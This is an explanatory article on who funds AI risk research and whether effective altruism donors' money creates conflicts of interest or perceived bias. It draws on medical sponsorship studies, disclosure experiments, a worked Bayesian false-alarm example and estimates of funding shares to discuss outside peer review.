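# Outside peer review and perceived bias in AI risk research funded by effective altruism donors

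## Who pays for AI risk research and what the dispute is about

AI risk research is the study of whether and how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. It includes forecasts of when powerful systems will arrive, arguments about how people might lose control of them, technical studies, and tests of particular AI models. A few donors connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, pay for much of this research, and the researchers tend to share a background and a social circle. Some critics, several of them inside the movement, want people from outside that circle to check the work. They say that without such checks the research will look biased, whether or not it is.

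### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a loose movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In an explainer carried by The Standard in October 2026, AFP traced the movement's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives in other countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty.

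Concern about AI risk developed separately from effective altruism. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, begins its history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at any cognitive task. In 2005, MIRI turned to the harm AGI might do. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, produced most of the early influential texts, though only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Yudkowsky's readers formed a community, the rationalists, who gathered on the blog LessWrong. From the early 2010s, the rationalists and the effective altruists became more closely connected.

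They came together largely because of an argument about expected value, which multiplies the chance of an outcome by how much is at stake. If AI could end human history, even a modest probability makes prevention worth a lot of money. In a comment on Bouchard's (2025) post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* on the EA Forum, the movement's main website for debate, Mjreard said that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify EA's current efforts. Another commenter, Arepo, answered that the calculation also depends on how likely AI is to arrive later and on how bad the competing catastrophes are, and that some of what is called AI safety work may make things worse. Most of the movement's spending on catastrophic risk has nonetheless been in line with Mjreard's view.

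### The donors

The largest EA donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook and Asana), and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion across all causes, including malaria vaccines and farm animals. According to Campos and Schiff, it had made $330 million in grants for AI risk by 2023, which made it the field's main grantmaker. It has also started to raise money from other donors, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the roughly $300 million they had given went to global health.

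Karnofsky, the GiveWell founder, later ran Open Philanthropy and built its AI programme. He once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AI risk researchers study. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Critics of that grant say it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Its defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety.

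Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each member of a panel of "recommenders" estimates how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines these judgments into grant amounts, which he can still adjust. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from twelve recommenders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates that about 86% went to AI. Recipients included the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group ($2,035,000), MIRI ($1,607,000) and METR, which tests AI models ($548,000).

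Sam Bankman-Fried was a third big donor for most of 2022. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. The FTX Future Fund opened in February of that year and planned to give out at least $100 million and as much as $1 billion before the year ended, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. After FTX collapsed, the fund's staff, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, resigned in November and told grantees in a public letter that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud in 2024. Campos and Schiff cite the episode as evidence that a field with a few wealthy donors takes on those donors' risks.

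AI companies and foundations outside EA also fund AI risk research. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes as holding over $10 million, gets money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, from Tallinn, and from foundations with no particular link to EA, such as the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Researchers funded by AI companies are not obviously more independent than those funded by EA donors.

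### What the research looks like

Much of this work is published outside journals. Authors post directly to LessWrong or the EA Forum, and readers vote and comment afterwards. Campos and Schiff point out that these platforms lack the usual checks of academic research, including formal peer review. Long reports appear on their authors' own websites, and the authors decide who sees the drafts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five who resigned from the Future Fund, published his essay *Situational Awareness* this way in 2024, and the AI Futures Project did the same with its scenario *AI 2027*.

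A preprint is an academic paper that its authors post publicly before any journal has reviewed it, and sometimes no journal ever does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, circulated as a preprint and still helped to bring the subject into mainstream academia. A journal article has passed review, though in computer science, conferences with their own reviewers fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. Model evaluations test a particular AI system for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The results usually appear on the evaluator's website or in the AI company's own documentation around the time of the model's release, which leaves little time for journal review. METR, whose independence from Anthropic came into dispute in 2026, mainly produces model evaluations.

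How much of the field falls into each category is disputed. Bouchard wrote that most of EA's work on AGI amounts to philosophical reasoning from hunches, that very little of it would get into a reputable journal, and that the part that does get in makes much narrower claims than the ones the movement acts on. Mjreard called this inaccurate and said that most of the work looks like METR's benchmarks, companies' policies for testing new models, research on the inner workings of models, studies of export controls, and tests for undesirable behaviour. Neither counted how much work there was of each kind. The disagreement matters for review because an outsider can rerun a benchmark but can only argue with a forecast built on judgment.

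### Five terms

A *conflict of interest* is a situation where a secondary interest, such as money or career, could influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. A surveyor who values a house and earns a commission if it sells has a conflict of interest, even if the valuation is accurate.

*Bias* is a systematic departure of questions, methods or conclusions from what the evidence supports. It can occur without anyone paying for a particular result. For example, a pollster who calls landlines at noon to ask about rush-hour trains will miss most commuters, and the results will be wrong in the same direction every time.

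*Perceived bias* is readers' belief that research is slanted, whether or not it is. If a football referee's brother plays for the home side, the away supporters will distrust a late penalty for that side, and may still distrust it after the replay shows a clear foul.

In *peer review*, independent experts in the author's field, usually anonymous, assess a manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. In *commissioned review*, the author's organisation or funder picks the reviewers and usually pays them, and the reviewers have no power to stop publication.

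An *outsider* is a reviewer without ties to effective altruism (EA). Those ties can be financial, professional, social or intellectual, and a reviewer may have some but not others. For example, an economist who has never had a grant from an EA donor but shares a flat with two AI forecasters is an outsider financially but an insider socially. The term is therefore clear only when the writer specifies which ties the reviewer lacks.

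### The comment on the EA Forum

In a December 2025 post, Bouchard wrote mainly that AI investment was a bubble that would burst, and that EA ought then to ask how it had come to believe in imminent AGI. Two days later, a reader who writes as AïdaLahlou answered that, whoever is right about AGI, EA needs peer-reviewed scrutiny from people who are "outsiders to both EA and AI". AïdaLahlou credited this demand to the post, but the post does not contain it. Bouchard had made a similar demand in a reply further down the thread, saying that EA barely has anything like peer review and that organisations that can afford to commission outside experts should do so by default.

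AïdaLahlou's comment is short and runs several claims together. They need different evidence, so it helps to pull them apart.

One claim is about funding and other personal interests. AïdaLahlou wrote that the lack of outside review provokes legitimate fears of bias because so many EA members have "personal (and financial) stakes in AI". In the terms above, this alleges a conflict of interest. Public records can often show whether one exists, but not which way it biases the research. A researcher whose salary depends on grants for AI risk might overstate the danger, while one with friends or shares at an AI company might understate it. Campos and Schiff have a similar worry, that the field's ties to AI companies could keep its main organisations from funding work those companies would find too hostile. But some grantees do criticise their funders. In the discussion under the resignation letter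 from the Future Fund, a commenter from MIRI wrote that MIRI had published a great deal of criticism of Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder, and did not think this had hurt its chances of further grants. That is one grantee's impression, and a grantee that had lost funding over its criticism might be less willing to post about it.

Separately, AïdaLahlou is inclined to be sceptical of conclusions from a small pool of people who are similar demographically, economically and in how they approach an issue. This objection would still apply if government money replaced every EA grant. Another commenter, Linch, replied in the same thread that EA members mostly think AGI is reasonably likely because the best available evidence points that way, and that ambitious altruists who had never met a rationalist would have reached the same view by 2025. Bouchard responded that some of the graphs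 behind this belief are invented and that readers misinterpret others. The exchange leaves open whether these people agree because they have looked at the same evidence or because they have the same blind spots. They won't settle that by arguing among themselves, but someone who came to the evidence by another route might.

AïdaLahlou wrote that leaving the general public out of the debate creates "the appearance (and often, more worryingly, the reality) of bias", and that this already harms EA. This is a different concern from the earlier sentence about expert reviewers, and a panel of anonymous specialists might do very little for public trust. AïdaLahlou also asks for an organised, funded opposition to test assumptions, which is a separate remedy and raises the awkward question of who would pay for it.

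The part about appearance is a claim about readers, and the comment is a small piece of evidence for it, since the commenter reports being put off. "Often the reality" is a much stronger claim, and the commenter gives no example. The closest example in the thread comes from Bouchard, who reported finding two methodological errors in a survey question from the Forecasting Research Institute. He thought one of them would probably have remained if a better-known critic, titotal, had not stepped in. If that account is right, the process for catching mistakes worked badly, but the errors would show bias only if they leaned in one direction.

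In February 2026 AïdaLahlou returned to the thread to say that AGI no longer seemed distant and that a very large investment in AI safety now looked justified. AïdaLahlou did not withdraw the call for outside review, which had never depended on AGI being far off. A simulation of AI progress that Tom Davidson built while working at Open Philanthropy had helped persuade AïdaLahlou.

### Questions for judging a piece of research

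Readers can use these questions, in order, to judge whether a piece of AI risk research has been checked well enough.

1. What does the critic allege? It could be a conflict of interest, an actual bias, or only a bad look. If it is bias, in which work, and in which direction?
2. Which ties exist? Look for money, career, social circle and prior opinion, and look for ties to AI companies as well as to EA donors, since the two may pull in opposite directions.
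3. Who could check the work? The reviewer has to lack the ties that matter for this allegation and still know enough to find a mistake. Ask also who would choose and pay the reviewer, and whether the job needs data or access to a model that only the authors or an AI company can give.
4. What did the check find? Look at whether the reviewers found errors, which way the errors ran, whether fixing them would change the conclusion, and whether the authors did fix them. If nobody has checked, the answer is that nobody knows yet, and a long list of ties under question 2 does not change that.

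## Telling conflict of interest, actual bias and the appearance of bias apart

Suppose an institute with a grant from an EA donor forecasts that AI is very dangerous, and a critic objects that the donor already believed this. The critic could be right about the grant and still be wrong about the forecast. The forecast could also overstate the danger for reasons unrelated to the grant, or it could be sound and still persuade nobody outside the donor's circle. Bias and perceived bias are separate problems because either can occur without the other. Biased research misleads people who act on it, but people also go wrong when they reject sound research because it looks biased, and better research would not prevent that second mistake.

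Doctors and medical researchers have argued about these distinctions for decades, largely because drug companies pay for so many of their trials, and they have some experimental evidence to draw on.

### A conflict is a circumstance

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, explains why a conflict of interest is a circumstance, not a judgment of anyone. For a researcher, the primary interest at risk is the integrity of the research. Secondary interests include money, promotion and the wish to help a friend, and most are legitimate as long as they don't outweigh the research. The committee drew on the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) gave a very similar definition.

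A researcher who says the money would never sway her may be telling the truth and still have a conflict of interest. Calling it a conflict describes her situation and implies nothing about her character.

The researcher might reply that people should judge her results rather than her finances. The committee thought this would rarely work. Many people who rely on research can't judge it, and those who can may only do so after the harm is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, where a reader's verdict depends on whether the researcher seems trustworthy. Investigating her motives instead would be intrusive and usually inconclusive. These objections apply even more strongly to forecasts of AI catastrophe than to drug trials, because nobody can wait for the catastrophe to find out whether the forecast was right.

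Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by how likely the influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, when the relationship is long and close, and when the researcher has a lot of discretion. The potential harm is greater when the work affects more people and when the researcher is accountable to nobody. An institute that gets its whole budget from an EA donor every year and publishes forecasts built on its staff's judgment has a much more severe conflict than a professor who once took $3,000 in travel money from that donor and then ran a standard benchmark. Independent review would reduce the institute's conflict, but only if the reviewers are effective and have no conflicts of their own.

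### Actual, apparent and potential conflicts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidelines for public officials divide conflicts of interest into actual, apparent and potential ones. If a civil servant who regulates AI owns shares in an AI company, her conflict is actual. If she sold the shares last year but a newspaper reports that she still owns them, the conflict is only apparent. If she owns the shares but works on fisheries, the conflict is potential, and it becomes actual if her department moves her to AI.

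The Institute of Medicine committee disliked this sort of scheme because it thought that contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts suggests there is no real conflict until someone gives in to temptation. By then, the problem is something like misconduct or a kickback, not a conflict of interest. The OECD can answer this objection, because its definition of an actual conflict requires only that the private interest exist, not that anyone has given in to it. It is harder to answer the committee's other objection, that if appearance alone counts as a kind of conflict, people can bring charges over circumstances that look suspicious only to the uninformed.

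Although the committee rejected "perceived conflict" as a category, it accepted that perceived bias does harm. It gave conflict-of-interest rules two purposes, protecting the integrity of professional judgment and sustaining public confidence in it. Sustaining confidence means avoiding conditions that would lead reasonable people to suspect improper influence, whether or not there is any. Because the standard is what reasonable people would suspect, an institute has a much stronger duty to answer a reader who knows about its funding and worries about it than one who is mistaken about the funding.

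The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) warns that perceived conflicts of interest can erode trust in science as much as actual ones. It asks authors to disclose their relationships so that readers can judge for themselves, which only works if readers know how to interpret a disclosure.

### Whether a belief can be a conflict

Much of the complaint about AI risk research concerns the researchers' prior beliefs rather than money. Many of them thought AI was dangerous before they received a grant, and critics suspect that they found what they expected to find. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) treats such beliefs as interests but not conflicts of interest, and offers three rules of thumb for telling the two apart. First, an investigator can, at least in theory, eliminate a conflict, for example by selling her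 shares, but she can't get rid of an interest such as her training. Second, a conflict pushes in a predictable direction. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when the tobacco industry distorted a whole literature on secondhand smoke.

Bero and Grundy drew the line there for practical reasons. If everything counts as a conflict, institutions stop trying to manage any of them. Rules against having opinions can also exclude the wrong people. In a 2005 case against Imperial Tobacco, a Scottish judge decided that the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. It found that each time an expert stepped aside over an "intellectual" conflict, the decision went the way industry wanted, and that no expert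 had to step aside for supporting a drug.

Others think that beliefs should count as interests. Under the code of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, a clear opinion that someone has reached through research or stated in public can be a personal interest in the topic. The code is reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*. *Understanding "interests"*, a 2025 paper, notes that non-financial conflicts have been studied less than financial ones but cites growing evidence that they cause problems too. *Beyond Money*, which is about doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide a treatment, argues that moral conviction may be a stronger source of conflict than money, partly because it can earn a person recognition from a group that shares it. This argument fits effective altruism well, since a researcher there may have colleagues,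 friends and funders who all think that AI risk is the most important problem in the world.

Bero and Grundy seem right about individuals. A researcher can't set aside her beliefs about AI, and a panel that excluded everyone with an opinion on AI risk would exclude most people who know anything about it. But their argument is weaker when a donor is involved. They say the direction of belief-driven bias is unpredictable because scientists can win fame on either side of a question, but it is fairly predictable within a group where most people already agree. They also say that one person's belief has limited reach, whereas sponsorship works as a "megaphone". A donor who shares the belief and mostly funds people who hold it amplifies it in the same way, even if no grantee has changed her mind for money.

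Their remedy for interests still looks sensible in this case. They would have grant panel members write down their backgrounds and positions, and would include people with contrasting opinions and people from outside the field. For AI risk research, this means adding sceptics to the panel while keeping reviewers who believe in the risk. They would treat financial conflicts more strictly. The chair would have none, fewer than half of the members would have any, and those members would leave the room when a relevant application came up.

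### What sponsorship does to medical research

To find out whether funding shifts results, researchers compare trials that companies paid for with trials that they didn't. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, medicine suits this method because most trial reports declare their funding, and trials within one area are often similar enough to pool. The largest synthesis is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues. It combines 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials. (Bero is the same Bero who argues that financial conflicts are the ones to worry about. By her own rules of thumb, her interest in the answer is not a conflict.)

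Trials sponsored by the manufacturer found that the product worked more often than independently funded trials did, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independently funded trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do. Sponsored trials also reached favourable overall conclusions more often, with a ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The conclusions of sponsored papers matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). On side effects, the reviewers had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to conclude much from.

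Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they randomised patients, concealed which treatment came next, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. They concluded that there is an industry bias that the usual tools for assessing trials can't explain. A gap in results does not prove bias by itself, since companies may fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. But the finding suggests that a reviewer with a checklist may miss the effects of funding.

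More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials (92.1%) funded by industry alone, and in about 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

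A sponsor can shape a study without anyone faking data. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the Cochrane review, lists the stages at which this can happen: the question, design, conduct, analysis, choice of which results to report, and "spin" in the write-up.

The choice of research questions can make a literature misleading even if every study in it is flawless. Bero and Grundy give the example of Coca-Cola, whose sponsorship shifted a field of public health research towards exercise as the answer to obesity and away from diet.

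The choice of comparison matters too. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews economic studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the company's own statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including rival statins. Each drug may have been the better buy for the patients and prices in its own study, but the choice of those patients and prices could itself have been biased.

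A sponsor can also choose researchers who already expect the answer it would like, so it doesn't have to pressure anyone. And it can choose which results to publish. Suppose twenty honest teams each test a useless drug, with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one team will find that the drug works. If the sponsor publishes only that team's paper, no reviewer will find anything wrong with it.

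### Donors who sell no product

A drug company makes money when a trial of its drug succeeds, but Coefficient Giving doesn't sell anything that becomes more valuable when a forecaster says AI is dangerous. The figure of 1.27 is therefore not an estimate of how far EA money shifts AI risk research.

The direction of any bias is also less clear than in drug research, where a company wants results that favor its drug. A donor who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI risk may prefer alarming results because they justify the spending, but ties to AI companies can create the opposite preference.

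A donor with no product to sell can still influence a field's findings, as funders in medicine can, by choosing which questions and people to fund. If a donor mostly funds researchers who think the risk is high, they will mostly publish conclusions that the risk is high, even if every one of them is honest and would have written the same thing unpaid. Whether EA donors select this way is an empirical question that can't be settled with the medical evidence.

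The comparison with medicine is much closer where an AI company pays for tests of its own models, because the company does sell the product. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors can come to depend on the companies they assess. Some assessors may also hold shares in an AI company or later take a job at one. Koivula and Tlaie argue that any of these ties can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud. They want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

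### What happens when people disclose

The standard response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let readers judge for themselves. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested how doctors use that information. They approached 503 American internists, of whom 269 took part. Each doctor read abstracts of trials of three imaginary drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods (strong, middling or weak) and the funder named in the abstract (a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or none).

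The doctors could tell good methods from bad, and the odds that they would be willing to prescribe were about three times as high for a strong trial as for a middling one. But they also marked trials down for industry funding. Compared with an abstract that named no funder, the odds ratios for a favourable answer were 0.63 for the trial's rigour, 0.71 for confidence in its results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe. Compared with NIH funding, the odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.52, so if an NIH-funded trial persuaded half of the doctors, the same trial with industry funding would persuade about a third. The penalty was similar for strong and weak trials.

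This worried the researchers who, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), felt that whether people believe a trial should depend mainly on its rigour rather than its funding disclosure. An editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* also deplored the doctors' attitude. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* sides with the doctors, pointing out that the reader of an abstract can't see whether a company withheld data, buried a negative trial or hired a ghostwriter. If these things happen more often with industry money, it is rational to trust industry trials less, though nobody knows by how much. The Cochrane finding that ordinary quality checks miss the industry effect also supports the doctors.

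The drugs didn't exist, so there was no right answer against which to judge whether the doctors' discount was too big or too small. The experiment may also exaggerate how much readers discount in ordinary life. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the doctors knew that the trials were imaginary and that the researchers wanted to study the effect of funding disclosures. According to a NEJM summary, the abstracts that named a drug company also gave the lead author a financial tie to it, so the doctors may have been reacting to that tie as much as to the funding.

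Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment he ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore and published with them in 2005. In it, 147 students guessed the value of jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their guesses were. Advisers examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases the estimator saw a note in large type under the suggestion disclosing that incentive.

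The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Cain explains that advisers who disclosed a conflict may have exaggerated more because they expected the other person to discount their advice, or because they felt that exaggerating was fair once the other person had been warned.

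The estimators moved further from the advice when they saw the warning, though that change could have been chance. Their average error still rose, from $5.14 with a hidden conflict to $6.69 with a disclosed one, and they seem to have earned less. The warned estimators' average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right. They did badly because their individual guesses appear to have scattered more widely around that average, with some estimators ignoring the warning and others overreacting to it.

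The jars were hard to judge, and most people guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes helped them. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another version with 261 people, real houses and fixed pairs of adviser and estimator. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand about $255,000.

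Later experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which it helps tend to make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Where bias is unintentional, as it often is in medicine, they think disclosed conflicts remain dangerous. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers reputations to protect. They report that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

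An AI forecaster who thanks a donor in a footnote differs from a student who earns cash for a high guess. She probably believes her forecast, and the donor doesn't pay her more for a higher one. The experiments don't show that the footnote will make her exaggerate, but they do give a reason not to treat it as a check on the work. Her readers, like the doctors and the students, learn that a tie exists but not how large any slant is.

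### How much a false-alarm rate is worth

The size of the slant matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A reader starts with a prior probability of 0.5 that an AI system is high-risk rather than low-risk. A research group then studies the system. If the risk is high, a careful group and a slanted group would each report high risk 90% of the time. If the risk is low, the careful group would wrongly report high risk 20% of the time and the slanted group 50% of the time.

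Picture 200 such systems, half of them high-risk. The careful group reports high risk for 90 of the dangerous systems and 20 of the safe ones. That makes 110 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so a reader who hears an alarm from this group should believe it with probability 90/110, or 0.82. The slanted group raises 90 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and the reader should believe it with probability 90/140, or 0.64. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the rule is:

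$$P(\text{high risk} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + f}$$

In this example, bias means an *f* of 50% where careful work would have given 20%. Perceived bias is a reader's belief that *f* is high. A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect that *f* might be high, but it doesn't indicate how high.

A reader can misjudge the group by assuming the wrong false-alarm rate. If the group is careful but she assumes a rate of 50%, her probability is 0.64 when it should be 0.82, and she undervalues sound work. If the group is slanted but she assumes 20%, those two numbers are reversed and she trusts the work too much.

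Disclosure mainly helps readers who trust the research too much. A reader who had assumed 20% learns about the grant, becomes suspicious and moves towards 50%. This is an improvement if the group really is slanted, but if the group is careful, she has moved from the right answer to the wrong one. Disclosure can help readers who undervalue the research only when they had imagined a tie that doesn't exist, or a bigger one than there is.

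Review can change *f* itself. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the slanted group's 50 false alarms, let every correct alarm through, and the authors withdraw the false ones that were caught. The false-alarm rate falls from 50% to 20%, and a reader who trusted the group all along is now right to do so. A suspicious reader will still undervalue the work unless she finds out what the reviewers did. Confidential review can therefore reduce actual bias without reducing perceived bias, while published reviews can help with both. Reviewers can only fix what they see, so they won't notice a study that no donor chose to fund.

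Replication helps with both errors because it gives readers evidence that doesn't depend on the first group. Suppose a second, careful group studies the same system and also reports high risk. The reader who had assumed 50% for the first group raises their estimate from 0.64 to 0.89, and the one who had assumed 20% goes from 0.82 to 0.95, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.18 to 0.06. If the second group reports low risk instead, their estimates drop to 0.18 and 0.36, so they still disagree, but both think the alarm was probably false.

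This arithmetic assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If the second group shares the first group's assumptions and would raise false alarms about the same systems, its agreement is much weaker evidence, and in the extreme case it is no evidence at all. With enough tests of actual models, researchers can count the false alarms and estimate *f* directly, but they can't do this for a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, because there is only one outcome to observe.

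### Whether appearance matters in itself

Someone might accept all this and conclude that appearances matter only as evidence. Readers look at funding because they don't know *f*. If they knew it, they would learn nothing more from the funding, and an institute with a low *f* would have no remaining problem. On this view, researchers should concentrate on being right and need not manage their reputation.

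This is correct for a reader who knows *f*, but hardly any reader does. A minister might pay for safety measures only if she thinks the probability of high risk is above 0.75. When a careful group raises the alarm, she should put the probability at 0.82 and pay. But if she dislikes the group's donor and assumes a false-alarm rate of 50%, she arrives at 0.64 and does nothing. If the system is dangerous, people then get hurt even though the research was sound. The Institute of Medicine committee likewise warned that valid research may not be accepted if secondary interests are prominent, and that distrust of one researcher can spread to colleagues and the whole profession. AïdaLahlou's claim that the appearance of bias is already harming effective altruism could therefore be true even if nobody ever finds a biased paper.

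The objection is right that an institute can improve its appearance without changing *f*. It could take the same donor's money through an intermediary with a neutral name, or recruit a distinguished advisory board that never reads the drafts. That may lead the minister to the right decision if the institute is careful, but if it is slanted, she will act on false alarms she would once have dismissed. She can't tell the two cases apart from outside, so she shouldn't trust either institute more because of the board. She has better reason to do so if outside reviewers read the drafts and can publish their findings without the institute's permission, because they would be much more likely to expose a slant.

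## Tracing the money behind a finding

A reader who suspects that money shaped a finding can work backwards from it, looking up who wrote the study, who paid for it, who funds the authors' employer, where that funder got the money and what else the funder owns. At each step she asks whether anyone stands to gain or lose from the study's conclusion. In a field this small, most researchers will have some connection to an EA donor, so finding one means little until she knows what kind it is.

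### Grading the ties

Suppose analysts at an institute report that a new AI model could help an amateur build a weapon. The closest tie a donor could have to that finding is a grant for the study itself. The donor knew the question beforehand, may have chosen it, and will see the answer before deciding on the next grant. The terms of the grant matter more than its size, because a donor who can edit drafts or delay publication has much more influence than one who only provides the money.

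Core funding pays an institute's salaries and rent whatever it studies, so it is tied less closely to any single result, but the analysts' jobs still depend on it. The key figure is the donor's share of the budget, since an institute that gets 10% of its income from one donor can risk annoying that donor and one that gets 80% probably can't. Some core grants are now very large. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announces $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

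An analyst may hope for a future grant from an EA donor, even if they have never received one, and that hope leaves no record. A reader can only look at the circumstances, such as whether a renewal was due and how many other donors would have funded the same work.

A funder may also own shares in a company that the research could help or hurt. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack post, gives the example of SaferAI, which rates AI companies. Its main funder, according to the post, is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The post concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings aren't simply friendly, but still objects to the arrangement. Such shares matter when the finding could affect their price and the funder has some influence over the researcher. A rating of Anthropic could easily affect the price of its shares, while a forecast of when AGI will arrive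 is only loosely connected to it.

Mere association covers everything else, such as a former employer, a conference talk, an old flatmate or a forum account. It deserves a low grade unless it comes with one of the other ties. A friendship with the person who approves the grants is more than association. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, so a relationship with either could matter a lot.

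On these grounds, a grant for the study and core funding that makes up most of a budget rank highest. Association ranks lowest, and the hope of future grants and a funder's equity can fall anywhere in between. A particular tie can then move up or down depending on the Institute of Medicine committee's tests of severity, such as how valuable the interest is and how much discretion the researcher has.

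Money that passes through intermediaries is harder to trace. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy. A professor who thanks the NSF in a footnote may therefore have received money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, without knowing it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small EA grantmaker, also got about 40% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy.

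### How much money, and how much of it from one donor

McAleese built his totals mainly from the grant databases of the big funders, counting work on risks from advanced AI but leaving out subjects such as privacy, fairness and jobs. He estimated total funding for 2024 at $111.2 million, of which $63.6 million, or 57%, came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, puts its own commitments for that year at $168 million. Its figure covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people), so different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million with $168 million raises the funder's share of the total to 78%.

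Other choices lower Open Philanthropy's share. McAleese left the AI companies' own safety teams out of the total, though he estimated separately that they cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Including them would cut the share from 57% to 44%. Academic funding from outside EA is even harder to estimate. His model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year, and he settled on about $1 million, partly because he thought EA funds already paid for most of the academic groups he had listed.

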